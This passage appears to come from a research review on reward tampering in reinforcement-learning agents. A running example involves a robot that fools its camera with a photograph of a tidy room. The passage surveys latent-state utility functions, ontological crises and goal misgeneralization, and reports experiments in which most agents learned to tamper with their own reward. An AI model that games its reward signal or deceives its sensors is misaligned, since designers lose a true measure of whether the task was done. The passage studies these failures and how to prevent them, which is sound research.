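|---|---|---|
| Reward for the latest image | Photograph | The robot does not need its camera for anything more valuable |
| Utility over the latent state of the room | Tidying | The model separates the room from its image, and the utility function ignores the sensor |
| MuZero-style, reward from the camera | Photograph | The model values the photograph correctly |
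| MuZero-style, reward from a person in the room | Tidying | The robot cannot mislead the person, and the model knows that the photograph earns nothing |
| General value function of the camera image | Photograph | As for reward from the latest image |
| General value function that includes clearing the lens | Tidying | The robot maximises the true answer and cannot tamper with the experiment |

### Finding the right variable

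The main objection to goals over latent states is that the designer has to find the right variable. Hibbard's agent learns its model after the designer has written its utility function, so the function has to contain a description that the agent can later match to something in the model. For example, a designer might write "John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to recognise John Smith and health. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things.

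Everitt and Hutter add that this may be very hard if the state is an uninterpretable vector in a neural network. The codes in such a vector can also differ between training runs, as in Dreamer. Ordinary reward avoids this difficulty because the designer only has to score the results. Choosing the right variable doesn't help if the model is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

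Hibbard replies that designers usually know a lot about the world their agent will act in. They can describe a target with text, images or measurements, and the agent can keep learning until it finds a match. For the playroom, a designer could train a classifier on latent states from tidy and untidy rooms. But the examples would have to include untidy rooms with a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, or the classifier might learn to detect the image of a tidy room instead of the room itself.

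Another reply, from Everitt and Hutter, lets the agent learn its utility function from reward but restricts its actions. For each state an action could lead to, the agent predicts how likely it is to receive each reward and, given its beliefs about its designer's goals, how likely the state is to deserve that reward. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. With the photograph in place, the robot might be certain of receiving a reward of 1 but think there is only a 20% chance that the state deserves it. The robot is therefore not allowed to use the photograph, even though nobody told it that photographs are a form of tampering.

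Everitt and Hutter prove that this restriction removes the incentive to tamper with the evidence about the designer's goals. Without the restriction, the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. The agent's two sets of beliefs must agree whenever its sensors are working, and they leave open how to ensure this in general. In their experiment, with ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states with working sensors were enough to align the beliefs. The agent must also give little or no weight to utility functions that directly value a high sensor reading.

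### When the model changes

Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function, because it judges the change by the function it already has. But an unchanged function can take on a different meaning when the agent gets a new model. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). Another model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function uses the first number as confidence in state 1, replacing the first model with the second reverses what the function rewards.

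de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers deeper changes. An agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that does not include atoms as basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

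De Blanc proposes translating between the old and new models. In his example, an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc looks for two maps, one from the new states to the old and one back. Translating a new state into an old one, predicting the result of an action in the old model, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction. A search adjusts the maps to make these differences as small as possible.

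In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell corresponded about equally to the two old middle cells. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also cannot preserve every goal. If an agent replaced the ten-state model of the loading corridor with the five-state one, the map would have to assign each cell a fixed probability of being loaded, and the agent would lose the goal of making deliveries.

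A goal defined over observations keeps its meaning when the agent's world model changes, because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal that stands in for it. A useful compromise is to base the goal on a question such as "What would I see if I cleared the lens and looked?" This question also keeps its meaning when the model changes, and it is harder to satisfy by putting a photograph in front of the camera.

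Designers could also update the reward function whenever they replace the model. An agent that expects a new model to change its behaviour may try to protect the current one, which would be a problem for developers who want to keep training it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will guide all its later actions.

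### How goals shape the state

So far, the goal has depended on the state representation, but it can also shape that representation. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, note that when we are hungry we see objects as edible or inedible, and when we are cold we see the same objects as possible sources of heat. They suggest that an agent's states should likewise emerge from its goals.

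*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) formally defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. Distributions that the agent finds equally desirable, within the limits of what it can tell apart, form a single *telic state*.

In one example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, with the goal of ending near position 2 and not near −2. It can distinguish probabilities only if they differ by more than 0.1. Its possible policies therefore fall into three states: those more likely to reach the good region, those more likely to reach the bad one, and those about equally likely to reach either. When the good region moved to 2.5, the agent could no longer reach the best state in one policy change of the allowed size. The algorithm added an intermediate state through which the agent could reach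 it.

For a robot that cares only about its camera image, a tidy room and a photograph of one belong to the same telic state, meaning that its goal does not distinguish between them. A learned representation can also persist after the goal that shaped it changes. For example, a robot that learned to clear floors may still classify rooms as clear or cluttered after its designer asks it to protect a half-built model railway.

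In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) agree that agents construct their own states, but argue that reward alone does not explain how. Organising a desk or writing a note brings no immediate reward, so an agent that learns only from reward has trouble discovering that these actions are useful. They propose a second drive, *coherence*, towards a good fit between the agent and its surroundings. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. They make a good case that reward can be a poor learning signal, but they don't show that such actions serve a purpose separate from reward, and they accept that the results should still maximise reward.

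### What a trained agent pursues

The conclusions above assume that the robot pursues the goal its designer gave it, which training does not guarantee. If the photograph was never available in training, "keep the room tidy" and "keep the camera image tidy" called for the same actions and earned the same rewards, so the training data cannot determine which goal the robot learned. A robot with a camera-based reward might leave the photograph alone, and one that learned from a human inspector might tape it up.

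*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI that had no chance to tamper with its reward mechanism during training could later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from that mechanism, and decide to control it.

Experiments confirm that an agent can learn a goal that differs from its training reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents in levels where the true goal and a proxy goal required different behaviour. Some agents did badly at the true goal but competently pursued the proxy, which the researchers had never used in training. In one game, a mouse collected more keys than it could use on the chests within reach. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict such behaviour from an agent's training history. Its agents learn to pursue either one object or two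 different objects in succession.

Two experiments from November 2026 gave agents a way to tamper with their own reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the reward depended on an internal level of satisfaction, and all 80 agents in four versions of the experiment learned to tamper. In two versions, the number that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 1 and 0. The agents typically tampered dozens of times per episode, sometimes more than a hundred. The best policies the researchers calculated tampered only once or twice and then reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps. Knowing what maximises the reward would therefore not have been enough to predict what these agents learned.

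*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) added an action that reset the agent's reward signal. Only 4 of 20 agents solved the task with this action available, compared with all 20 without it. But late in training, the agents used the action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The paper treats the fall in performance as its main evidence and calls its test for tampering weak. The chance to tamper can ruin training even if tampering doesn't become the agent's main activity.

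Few experiments have tested whether the state representation affects the learned goal. The comparisons above do not, because they vary the opportunity to tamper or the way the agents were trained. One hypothesis is that a state that already represents the room makes "keep the room tidy" easier to learn. A direct test would train Dreamer-style and MuZero-style robots on the same camera-based reward without the photograph, then give both robots access to it.
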